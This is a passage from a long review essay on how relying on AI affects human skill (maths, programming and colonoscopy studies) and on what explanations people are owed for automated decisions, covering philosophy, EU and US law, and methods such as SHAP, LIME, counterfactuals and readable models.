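Part of this difference came from a flaw in the design. The researchers left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but a person who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by copying from the AI. They kept 97% of the AI group and only 74% of the others, so the AI group probably contained more people who were bad at fractions.

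They corrected this in a second experiment with 667 people by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions, and took it away when the other group lost the AI. The difference shrank to 71% right for people who had used the AI against 77% for the comparison group, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could have been chance. A third experiment with 201 people used reading questions from practice papers for the SAT, the American university entrance test. People who had used the AI then got 76% right, against 89% for the comparison group, and skipped 8%, against 1%.

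The likeliest explanation is that some participants were less willing to try. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot cannot have made adults forget fractions, and the participants received the same pay whatever they did and knew they could skip problems without penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. The comparison group had also just practised on a dozen problems, while many AI users had only copied the answers.

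In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked it for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked without AI throughout. The groups had done about equally well on the first easy problems, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who wanted only answers may have cared less from the start. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so the experiment did not measure how long the effect lasts.

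### Never acquiring the skill

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the main studies. In the best known, Bastani and colleagues (2025) followed about a thousand high-school pupils practising mathematics. Pupils with a chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse on the exam they then took alone.

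A third group used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better in practice than pupils who had no AI, but their exam results were not detectably different. The hints appear to have prevented the harm. Bastani and colleagues assigned the kind of help at random, so the pupils' motivation cannot explain the difference between the groups.

Fan explains this with an old distinction between performance, which is how well people do while practising, and learning, which is what they retain later under different conditions. Recalling a method, getting stuck and correcting mistakes make practice feel harder but often make learning last longer. An AI that does this work for people improves their performance but removes part of the learning.

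In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among working programmers. They asked 52 people to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once that none of them had used. Half had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where the research took place, gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished, while four of the 26 others ran out of time.

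The largest difference was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone. People need debugging skills to check code that an AI has written, so relying on AI while learning may make them worse at supervising it.

The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of working. Four people had the chatbot write everything, finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and they averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. Two had the chatbot write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code, and they averaged 86%. These groups are far too small to rank the methods, and the programmers chose how they worked. The researchers had also told everyone to work as fast as they could, which gave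 them little reason to learn.

Studies disagree about whether using AI harms learning. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. But Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an AI raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a supervised test taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

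### Losing a skill

Most evidence about experienced people losing a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video. In a review of 44 randomised trials, doctors detected at least one adenoma in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it.

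Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who have used AI in colonoscopies perform without it. The 19 doctors worked at four Polish centres, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that women made up 62% of the first set of patients and 55% of the second. That difference can't explain the drop, because men have more adenomas, so the second set should have produced a higher rate. Other differences between the sets might explain it, since it is unclear why some patients were examined without AI. Budzyń and colleagues also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

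A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was not clearly different from the starting rate.

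The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors' rate afterwards runs from about 23% to about 31%, so they could have lost as much as 5 points, compared with 6 in Poland. Three of the six doctors did worse than before and three did better.

Both results could also be right. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients while the researchers measured their work on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. An eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the software is on. If the Polish doctors had got used to waiting for the software to mark something, they still had the skill but were not using it, and may have quickly started using it again.

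A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years in what doctors detected without AI. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents this as reassuring, but doctors tend to improve with practice, so three years of experience could hide a loss caused by the AI. There is little evidence so far for the separate worry that new doctors trained with AI never learn to look for themselves. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with the software, but the study included only six doctors.

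### Why the results differ

| Study | Help from the AI | Test without it | When | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Full answers on request | Similar problems | At once | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues | Solutions, or only hints | Exam | After practice | Worse with solutions, no clear difference with hints |
| Shen and Tamkin | Code or explanations on request | Quiz on the new tool | At once | Worse |
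| Cruces and colleagues | Analysis and drafting | Cause of the same problem | At once | Slightly better or no different |
| Contractor and Reyes | Text or explanations on request | Supervised test | At once and a week later | Better |
| Barcaui | Unrestricted chatbot | Surprise test | 45 days later | Worse |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Marks on live video | Other patients | While still using AI | Worse |
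| Pedersen and colleagues | Marks on live video | New patients | After the AI was gone | No clear change |

The quality of the AI strongly affects how well people do the task at hand, as Shaw and Nave found, but it has much less effect on what they keep. In the fraction experiments, the assistant had the correct solutions, and people still did worse afterwards. A more accurate AI might even give people less practice, because they would have fewer errors to find.

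How people work with the AI seems to matter more. In most of these studies, those who asked for explanations or worked for longer kept more than those who took the answer. Fan cautions that experiments have assigned people a kind of assistant but never a way of thinking, so the difference may arise because careful people use AI carefully. Still, the experiments that changed the assistant point the same way. Besides Bastani's experiment with hints, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise empathic conversation while an AI judged and guided them, and their skill improved by nearly one standard deviation.

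The content of a test matters more than its timing. Results have been both better and worse on immediate tests, and also on tests taken a week or more later. Restating a diagnosis that an AI has just supplied is much easier than finding a bug in unfamiliar code, so an experiment that tests only that kind of recall will tend to find less harm.

Unsupervised tests can hide the harm altogether. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on problems that it could solve for them. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. A bank that judged its loan officers only by the assessments they wrote with AI would miss a similar decline.

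## What is owed to the person the decision affects

If a bank's loan officers can assess an application only with an AI's help, applicants are the most likely to suffer. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her may get a score, a well-written letter or nothing. Some philosophers and lawyers think the bank should tell her how its system reached the output. Others think it should tell her why the refusal is correct, which can be a different answer.

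### Causes without reasons, and reasons without causes

If a postcode pushes a credit score over the limit, it explains the refusal but does not justify it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) takes this distinction from the philosophy of action, where a motive can explain what someone did without making it right.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a woman called Aisha who applies for a mortgage. An automated system refuses her because her recorded debts are too high for her income. But the bank's file overstates her debts, perhaps because a clerk mistyped the figure, and her real debts are within the limit. The recorded figure caused a refusal that nothing justifies.

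The philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu describe a patient, Dave, who has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but would probably leave him with mouth ulcers, nausea and no appetite. He comes from a culture that cares a great deal about food, and sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy it with his community. His doctor, Susan, is inclined to recommend chemotherapy. A decision-support system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity. That recommendation is right because of his feelings about food, not his ethnicity, although the system may have picked up those feelings only through their correlation with ethnicity.

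The cause of a decision is often also the reason that justifies it. If a bank refuses a loan because the repayments would take most of the applicant's income, and they really would, the bank can tell her both in one sentence.

### The case for giving reasons

Muralidharan and Savulescu argued in 2026 that decision-makers owe the people they affect an account of why the decision is correct, and that anyone who has such an account does not also need to know how the algorithm works. They describe a system in which an opaque model makes a recommendation and a second model, trained on the relevant subjects, including moral philosophy, writes an argument that the recommendation is correct. This post-hoc explanation may not match how the first model reached its output. A person then reads the argument and accepts or rejects the recommendation.

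Their reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Decision-makers owe the people they affect the reasons that make a decision correct, in a form those people can follow.
2. Models usually reach their outputs through proxies, which are measurable things that tend to go along with what matters.
3. Openness about a model shows which proxies it used, but not whether they go along with what matters in this case.
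4. An argument for the decision states directly what matters.
5. So decision-makers owe people the argument, and openness about the model adds nothing that they owe.

A parole board could show that its psychiatrist is extremely reliable at predicting who will reoffend, and this might entitle the board to believe her. But her record wouldn't explain how it could be true that a particular prisoner is still dangerous, or that he no longer is. The prisoner would want that explanation if he had to stay in jail, and the public would want it if the board released him.

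How much of the reasoning people need to understand depends on their role in the decision. Dave needs to see how palliative care fits his priorities, and can take Susan's word for what chemotherapy would do to him. Susan has to be able to connect his condition and the treatment to the likely outcome.

For the second and third steps, Muralidharan and Savulescu use a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. A healthcare system used an algorithm to decide which patients should get extra resources. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the healthcare system treated that cost as a measure of medical need. The predictions were accurate for both black and white patients. But black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, so they tended to be sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost. The algorithm therefore underestimated black patients'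 needs.

Muralidharan and Savulescu point out that someone could know exactly how the algorithm calculated cost without learning any of this. Whether its decisions were right also depends on what the resources are for. If the resources should go to the patients who would benefit most rather than to the sickest, cost might be a fair guide.

Openness was not enough, but it helped a great deal. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the error to its source because they knew the algorithm was predicting cost. If it had instead given each patient a plausible argument that they needed no extra care, the researchers would have had to guess where to look.

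An example from Babic and colleagues has the same weakness. They imagine a simple algorithm that ranks patients fairly for donated organs, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They argue that understanding does not guarantee trust, because people who understood this algorithm would trust it less. But those people would be right to, and they would know about the sports car rule only because the algorithm was open.

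The argument is more persuasive about Susan. She knows that the system is more reliable than she is, but she has gone over her own reasoning and found no mistake. Either the system is wrong this time or she has missed something, and she can't tell which from its overall record. Learning that it used Dave's ethnicity would not help her either. If its explanation is that the side effects would spoil what Dave values most, she can see what she overlooked in her own notes. She can also ask him, and she should, because plenty of people who love food would still choose the extra years.

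### Better reasons against a better record

Someone who thinks that reliability is what matters could object that the written argument is unnecessary. Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine a System A that is right 99% of the time but gives no reasons, and a System B that is right 80% of the time and supports every answer with an argument. According to the objection, people should follow A whenever the two disagree.

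Suppose that the systems answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong.

- A is right and B is wrong on 0.99 × 0.20 × 10,000 = 1,980 questions.
- B is right and A is wrong on 0.80 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 80 questions.

A is therefore right in 1,980 of the 2,060 disagreements, or about 96%, which gives odds of about 25 to 1 in its favour. Assuming independence does not understate B's chances by much, because even if B were right on every question that A got wrong, the odds would still be 20 to 1 in favour of A.

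Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that the odds can change once someone reads B's argument. A is wrong 1% of the time, and B may have found a fact showing that this is one of those times. For example, NarxCare flagged a woman for drug misuse because of her pets' prescriptions. If a second system had pointed out that a vet wrote them, and her doctor had checked, the first system's track record would no longer have mattered. A reason like this is far more than 25 times as likely to turn up when B is right as when it is wrong.

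Most arguments are harder to check. Suppose a reader follows A unless B's argument convinces her. B's argument convinces her in 90% of the disagreements in which B is right, which corrects 72 of A's mistakes. If it also convinces her in 20% of the disagreements in which B is wrong, she abandons 396 of A's correct answers. She ends up right 95.8% of the time, compared with 99% if she had ignored B. To benefit from B, she must be convinced in fewer than about 1 in 27 of the disagreements in which B is wrong. Few readers are likely to be that careful, given how often people in Shaw and Nave's experiments accepted a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles.

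Muralidharan and Savulescu accept that people can fall for bad arguments, but reply that whether an argument supports its conclusion is a separate question from whether readers can tell. This is true, but the support is of no use to a reader who cannot recognize it. They add that nobody has to choose between reliability and reasons, because one system could offer both. The reader would still have to be careful about overruling such a system. If it were 99% reliable, it would make about 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. A reader who corrected half of those errors would still do worse than one who accepted every answer if she also rejected more than about 1 in 200 of the correct ones. Sending doubtful cases for review would be safer than reversing them.

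Their third point is that people are better at finding mistakes in other people's arguments than at producing sound ones themselves, which is why journals use peer review. They expect an argument for a wrong decision to contain a false fact or a bad inference, but it may only leave something out. A letter refusing a loan could state the applicant's income and debts correctly but omit that her largest debt ends next month. The loan officer could check every line without finding an error, while the applicant would notice the omission at once. This is a strong reason to send the argument to her as well as to the officer.

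### What causes reveal about discrimination

An argument that sounds reasonable in each case can hide discrimination across many cases. Muralidharan and Savulescu themselves give the example of Sam, a black man with a credit score of 680 who applies for a loan. The bank's model is biased against black applicants, but the second model justifies the refusal on the grounds that his score is below 720. The bank usually rejects similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either limit would be reasonable, so the banker approves each decision without noticing that the limits differ.

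They reply that openness about the model would not solve the problem, because an auditor would still have to compare many decisions, and can do so using the stated reasons. They also argue that race is almost bound to influence even a fair estimate of repayment, directly or through proxies such as a postcode, because past injustice has affected people's wealth in ways lenders cannot fully measure. So they hold that finding race in a model does not prove the procedure unfair, and they count the procedure as fair if a human banker applies one reasonable standard to everyone, even if the model advising her does not.

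This seems too lenient. US law generally forbids lenders to take an applicant's race into account, however well it predicts repayment. Comparing stated reasons would expose the bank in Sam's case only because 660 and 720 are easy to compare. A second model could cite a short credit history for one applicant and irregular income for another, and no two letters would contradict each other. The auditor would have to test each reason, for example by counting how many white applicants with equally short histories got loans. An auditor who knew what the model responds to could find the right reasons to test more quickly.

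Bias can also stay hidden because the people running a system benefit from secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, start with a CV-screening program Amazon developed, which systematically disadvantaged women. Companies say secrecy protects their inventions or stops applicants from gaming the system. Cofone and Strandburg think these claims can be true but can also be excuses. They propose that decision-makers disclose their error rates for different groups, which gives away no trade secret. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, the company would have to justify them or reveal more. Outsiders could then find discrimination without understanding the model, but Sam still could not tell from the error rates whether it happened to him.

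### What a person needs to contest a decision

Huang and Grote separate three things people want from explanations. The first is a justification for using the model at all, which experts have to supply by testing it on the whole population. The second is recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision next time. The third is contestability, which they define as having information that gives a person a basis for demanding that a past decision be revoked. This information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, not prove that the decision was wrong.

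Muralidharan and Savulescu think causes are useless for this purpose, because how a system reached its output does not affect whether the decision meets the right standards. In their view, Dave could not reasonably reject palliative care just because his ethnicity influenced the recommendation. They also think reasons are more helpful for planning. If Sam learns that the model marks him down for being black, he can do nothing to change that, but he may be able to raise his credit score.

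Huang and Grote's examples suggest that people sometimes need to know what caused a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after doing badly on personality tests. The discrimination lawsuit that followed depended on the claim that he would have got an interview with a better test result. An employer that sent him a sensible account of why someone else was better qualified would have justified its decision but hidden the most important fact, which was the test's role in it.

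In another example, a hospital's model rates a vegan called Yaojun as likely to suffer from chronic fatigue. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue, so the prediction looks sensible. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron. If he knows that his diet drove the prediction, and also knows a good deal about iron, he can explain why the prediction probably doesn't apply to him.

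A common way to give people causes is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to their data that would have changed the output. Suppose a lender's score is

600 + 2 × age − 45 × (house moves in the past five years),

and the lender accepts anyone who reaches 600. A 30-year-old who has moved twice scores 570. She would have scored 615 if she had moved only once, and exactly 600 if she had been 45. Both statements are true. The first sounds like a fair comment on how settled she is, and the second points to age discrimination. A lender that could choose would send her the first.

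Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to ask the model their own questions. A model that rejects a woman from an ethnic minority might still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. She would find this out only by asking about the combination. With 3 characteristics that might be improper grounds, each with one alternative, there are 7 combinations to try, and with 10 there are 1,023. Companies would have to limit the number of questions, because someone who asked enough could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Huang and Grote suggest that a case worker could help people choose their questions, though they admit this would cost money.

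The bank could offer Aisha a simpler remedy by showing her the data in her file and asking whether it is correct. Correcting errors like the one in her file doesn't require a theory of the model or an argument that the refusal was right.

### Whether people meet the same standard

A human loan officer probably wouldn't tell an applicant the real cause of a refusal either, and might not know it. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a tidy young applicant than an unshaven one. People are often mistaken about why they made a decision, and make up reasons afterwards without realising it.

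Zerilli and colleagues object to demanding more from machines than from people, though not to a right to an explanation itself. A person who stays at home on a Saturday night can explain that she is saving to buy a house, and nobody expects her to list her brain states. Judges give reasons of the same kind. But in 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords said that AI systems with a substantial effect on people's lives should have to give a full and satisfactory explanation of their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues fear that such demands would keep accurate systems out of medicine, law and finance, where they could do the most good. Babic and colleagues make a similar comparison with American appeal courts, which review whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what the judge's true motives were.

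The comparison leaves out discrimination cases, which matter most here. When an employee alleges discrimination, courts ask whether the employer's stated reason is a pretext.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines are no more opaque than people, but denies that the same degree of openness is therefore enough for both. The hidden parts of human judgement vary little between people and change slowly, so people have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems differ widely and change quickly, and they may discriminate, and conceal it, in new ways. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

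Hill gives a good reason to examine machines more closely, though it supports testing them thoroughly more directly than explaining each decision to the person affected. It is also practical to require more of a machine, because a bank can change one entry in an applicant's record and run the model again, often in seconds, whereas nobody can make a loan officer forget an applicant and judge her again as a man. The bank may therefore be able to give, with little effort, an explanation that would be impossible to get from a person.

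### What the law requires

The law in both Europe and the United States mostly requires decision-makers to explain what caused a decision. The most detailed judgment on the subject is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company refused a woman the court calls CK a contract costing 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

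CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The firm had told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the firm had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by telling her so little. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the firm had already done enough, although the firm had told her nothing new.

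CK took the city to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The expert also thought she should see a list of scores the firm had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's explanation. The Austrian judges had reason to want such a check, because the information CK had received indicated that her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. They asked the EU court what the law required.

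On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The GDPR lets people contest decisions that a machine makes alone, and the court reasoned that they cannot do so properly without understanding what led to the decision. The firm must tell CK which of her data it used and how, and explain why the result it gave her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

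Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible to the person concerned. Complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. The court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That would be easy to understand, but whoever chooses the change has a lot of control over what she learns, as with the applicant who had moved house twice.

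The formula could still help an expert to check whether the explanation is true. If a company says that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This is sensible, because the person gets an explanation she can use and someone with more expertise can examine the material behind it. The EU court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. The ruling did not decide CK's dispute, which went back to the court in Vienna.

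The GDPR right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit scoring. If the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Those elements presumably include a loan officer's own grounds for agreeing with a score, so Article 86 may require some of the reasons that Muralidharan and Savulescu want.

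By its terms, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates, which would include Article 86. But the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can use the right before December 2027.

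In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for these. Under Regulation B, which sets out the details, a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation requires the lender to name the main factors that actually counted against the applicant, such as the age of their car, even if the connection with repaying a loan is unclear. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor mattered.

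Muralidharan and Savulescu could fairly object that an applicant who is told her car counted against her has learned a proxy and still does not know why the refusal is correct. But she can check the car's age and tell the lender if it has the age wrong. She can also ask what a car has to do with her ability to repay. The lender may have no good answer, and the duty to state reasons does not require one.

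## Explanations and arguments that the machine supplies

A lender whose model adds up a few points can see which ones counted against an applicant. If the model has millions of weights, the lender usually needs other software to supply the reasons. Some programs assign each of the applicant's details a share of the score. Language models write out reasoning with their answers, and researchers have also had models argue against each other before a judge.

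The explanations a machine supplies look like those a person who understood the decision would give. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities that they may have. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, plausible if readers find it coherent, and useful if it helps them do something, such as decide correctly. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, and someone who reads only the explanation has no way to tell.

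### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution splits a prediction into amounts, one for each input. Suppose a bank's model estimates a default risk of 0.10 for the average applicant and 0.31 for one particular woman. An attribution shares out the difference of 0.21 among her income, her debts and whatever else the model uses. The best-known method, SHAP, relies on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. The share of input i is

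φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the model's average prediction when it has only the inputs in S. The first bracket is a weight, which turns the sum into an average over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. The second is the change in the average prediction when i is added to S.

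With two inputs there are two orders. Suppose the estimate is 0.10 with no information, 0.16 with income alone, 0.20 with debts alone and 0.31 with both. If income comes first, it adds 0.06 and debts add 0.15. If debts come first, they add 0.10 and income adds 0.11. The averages are 0.085 for income and 0.125 for debts, and under the formula they always add up to the total increase, here 0.21. With 20 inputs there are over a million groups, so software often estimates the shares from a sample.

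A model can't really run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other borrowers, which it can do in more than one way. For example, a model might use only income, and give a risk of 0.30 to people with low incomes and 0.10 to people with high ones. Half the borrowers in its town have low incomes and low rents, and the other half have high incomes and high rents. An applicant with a low income and a low rent gets 0.30, which is 0.10 above the average. If the software fills in a missing income with values from all the borrowers, it attributes the whole 0.10 to her income and nothing to her rent. If it uses only borrowers with the same rent, her rent is as informative as her income, and it attributes 0.05 to each. The bank would then tell her that her low rent counted against her, although the model never used it.

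Filling in values from all the borrowers means the model also scores people with low incomes and high rents, who don't exist in this town, and a more complicated model might give them any score. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) warns that common versions of SHAP assume that inputs vary independently, and can mislead when they don't.

LIME, another popular method, makes many small changes to the applicant's data, records the model's output each time, fits a weighted sum to the results, and gives the weights as the explanation. The weights can vary with how LIME makes the changes, and a weighted sum poorly describes a model that is strongly nonlinear near the applicant's data.

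### When the explanations disagree

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to credit risk models. Eight features appeared in both methods' top ten, but in a different order. LIME ranked owning a home first, and SHAP ranked it eleventh. The study also had a language model write an explanation from the four largest SHAP shares. Since even the five largest made up only 67% of the total, the explanation left out more than a third of what had moved the score.

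Explanation methods also disagree outside credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). It also cites a proof that no method can have every property that people intuitively want from an attribution. It argues that many of these disagreements are harmless, because the methods calculate different quantities and should not be expected to agree. The two ways of treating the rent are an example, since each correctly answers a different question about the same model. But few people who receive a list of "main factors" will know which question it answers. *XALIGN* (2026) points out that methods can even differ on whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down.

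A trivial change to the data can have a similar effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced a continuous feature such as age with bands, without changing the model. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in some tests a SHAP share changed substantially in up to 94% of cases while the class stayed the same. The ranking of the features barely changed, so in these tests it was far more reliable than the sizes of the shares.

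An explanation can also change when the model changes and the explanation method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 datasets to compare pairs of models that made the same prediction. The two models differed on at least one of the three most important features in 76.8% of pairs, and had none of the three in common in 8.0%. Both explanations may be correct, because each describes its own model. But an applicant who wants to know what makes her a bad risk will get an answer that depends on which model the bank chose.

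One response is to trust an explanation when several methods produce it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, accept this only in part. Nobody has a verified explanation of why a network did what it did to check the methods against, so they might all agree and be wrong. Schuster and Boge would count agreement between methods as support only once each method is shown to be consistent with itself across relevantly similar cases. That is sensible, but a consistent method can still assign 0.05 to the unused rent variable every time.

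### The smallest change that would alter the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have got a refused applicant accepted, such as one fewer house move, without dividing up the score. To produce one for an applicant with data x, a program searches for the data x′ that the model would accept and that has the smallest distance d(x, x′).

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose monthly income, minus twice their monthly repayments, is at least 1,000. An applicant who earns 2,000 and repays 700 scores 600. She would pass if she earned 400 more or repaid 200 less. The cut in repayments is the smaller change in money but the larger as a percentage, at 29% compared with a 20% rise in income. Which change counts as smallest therefore depends on the measure of distance that the program's designer chooses. Other programs look for the most similar past case that had the opposite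 result, which at least guarantees that the comparison is with a real person.

Counterfactuals have an advantage over attributions because anyone who can run the model can check them. But they are facts about the model, not about lending. For example, closing an old credit card might raise a loan applicant's score above the approval cutoff without making her any more likely to repay.

### Models simple enough to read

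The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018) that lenders and courts should not need any of these methods. Many explanations are in effect simpler models that imitate the original. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the original, but an imperfect one is wrong in some cases, and people who don't know which ones can't safely rely on it at all.

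An imitation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produced them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. All three are correlated in the data, so a fairly accurate imitation could contain the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black, which would badly mislead a judge about how the model works.

Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read in full. One machine learning program, given data from Broward County in Florida, produced this one:

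1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list's error rates on those data are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A judge can see at once that the list leaves out how serious the current charge is, and can allow for that. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

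She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed set of data. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data and in their own assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm would have.

Her argument against imitations is sound, but it doesn't cover every kind of explanation. A counterfactual can be exactly true of one applicant without reproducing the rest of the model. A readable model shows what caused a decision, but the cause may not be a good reason. A 19-year-old man who asks why the list classifies him as a risk will learn that it is because he is 19 and male, though he and his lawyer can at least see what to object to. The case for readable models is strongest in lending and bail,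 where the data are tables of facts, but nobody has a short list of rules that can do what a chatbot does.

### In defence of explaining afterwards

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, responds to such criticism by pointing out that nobody expects people to list their brain states when they explain a decision. The philosopher Daniel Dennett noted that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims is often enough to assess whether a decision is justified, provided that the explanation tracks the system's behaviour.

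The rule about race would track a reoffending model quite well on past records, but it would fail if someone changed only the race in a record and ran the model again. Zerilli's standard can therefore exclude Rudin's worst example only if someone runs that test.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends the use of post-hoc explanation methods in science. Like Zerilli, Oh compares models with people, who often misreport their own reasoning. Oh would treat an explanation of a model as a hypothesis to be tested against the world, much as the mathematicians who studied knots did with their network. Oh admits that many popular methods did no better than random attribution in one set of tests, and does not defend those. A loan officer assessing one applicant is in a worse position than a laboratory scientist, because she cannot run an experiment on whether debt causes default.

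Explanations have proved useful for finding faults in a model. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on the image, and acknowledges that even a post hoc explanation would have exposed this.

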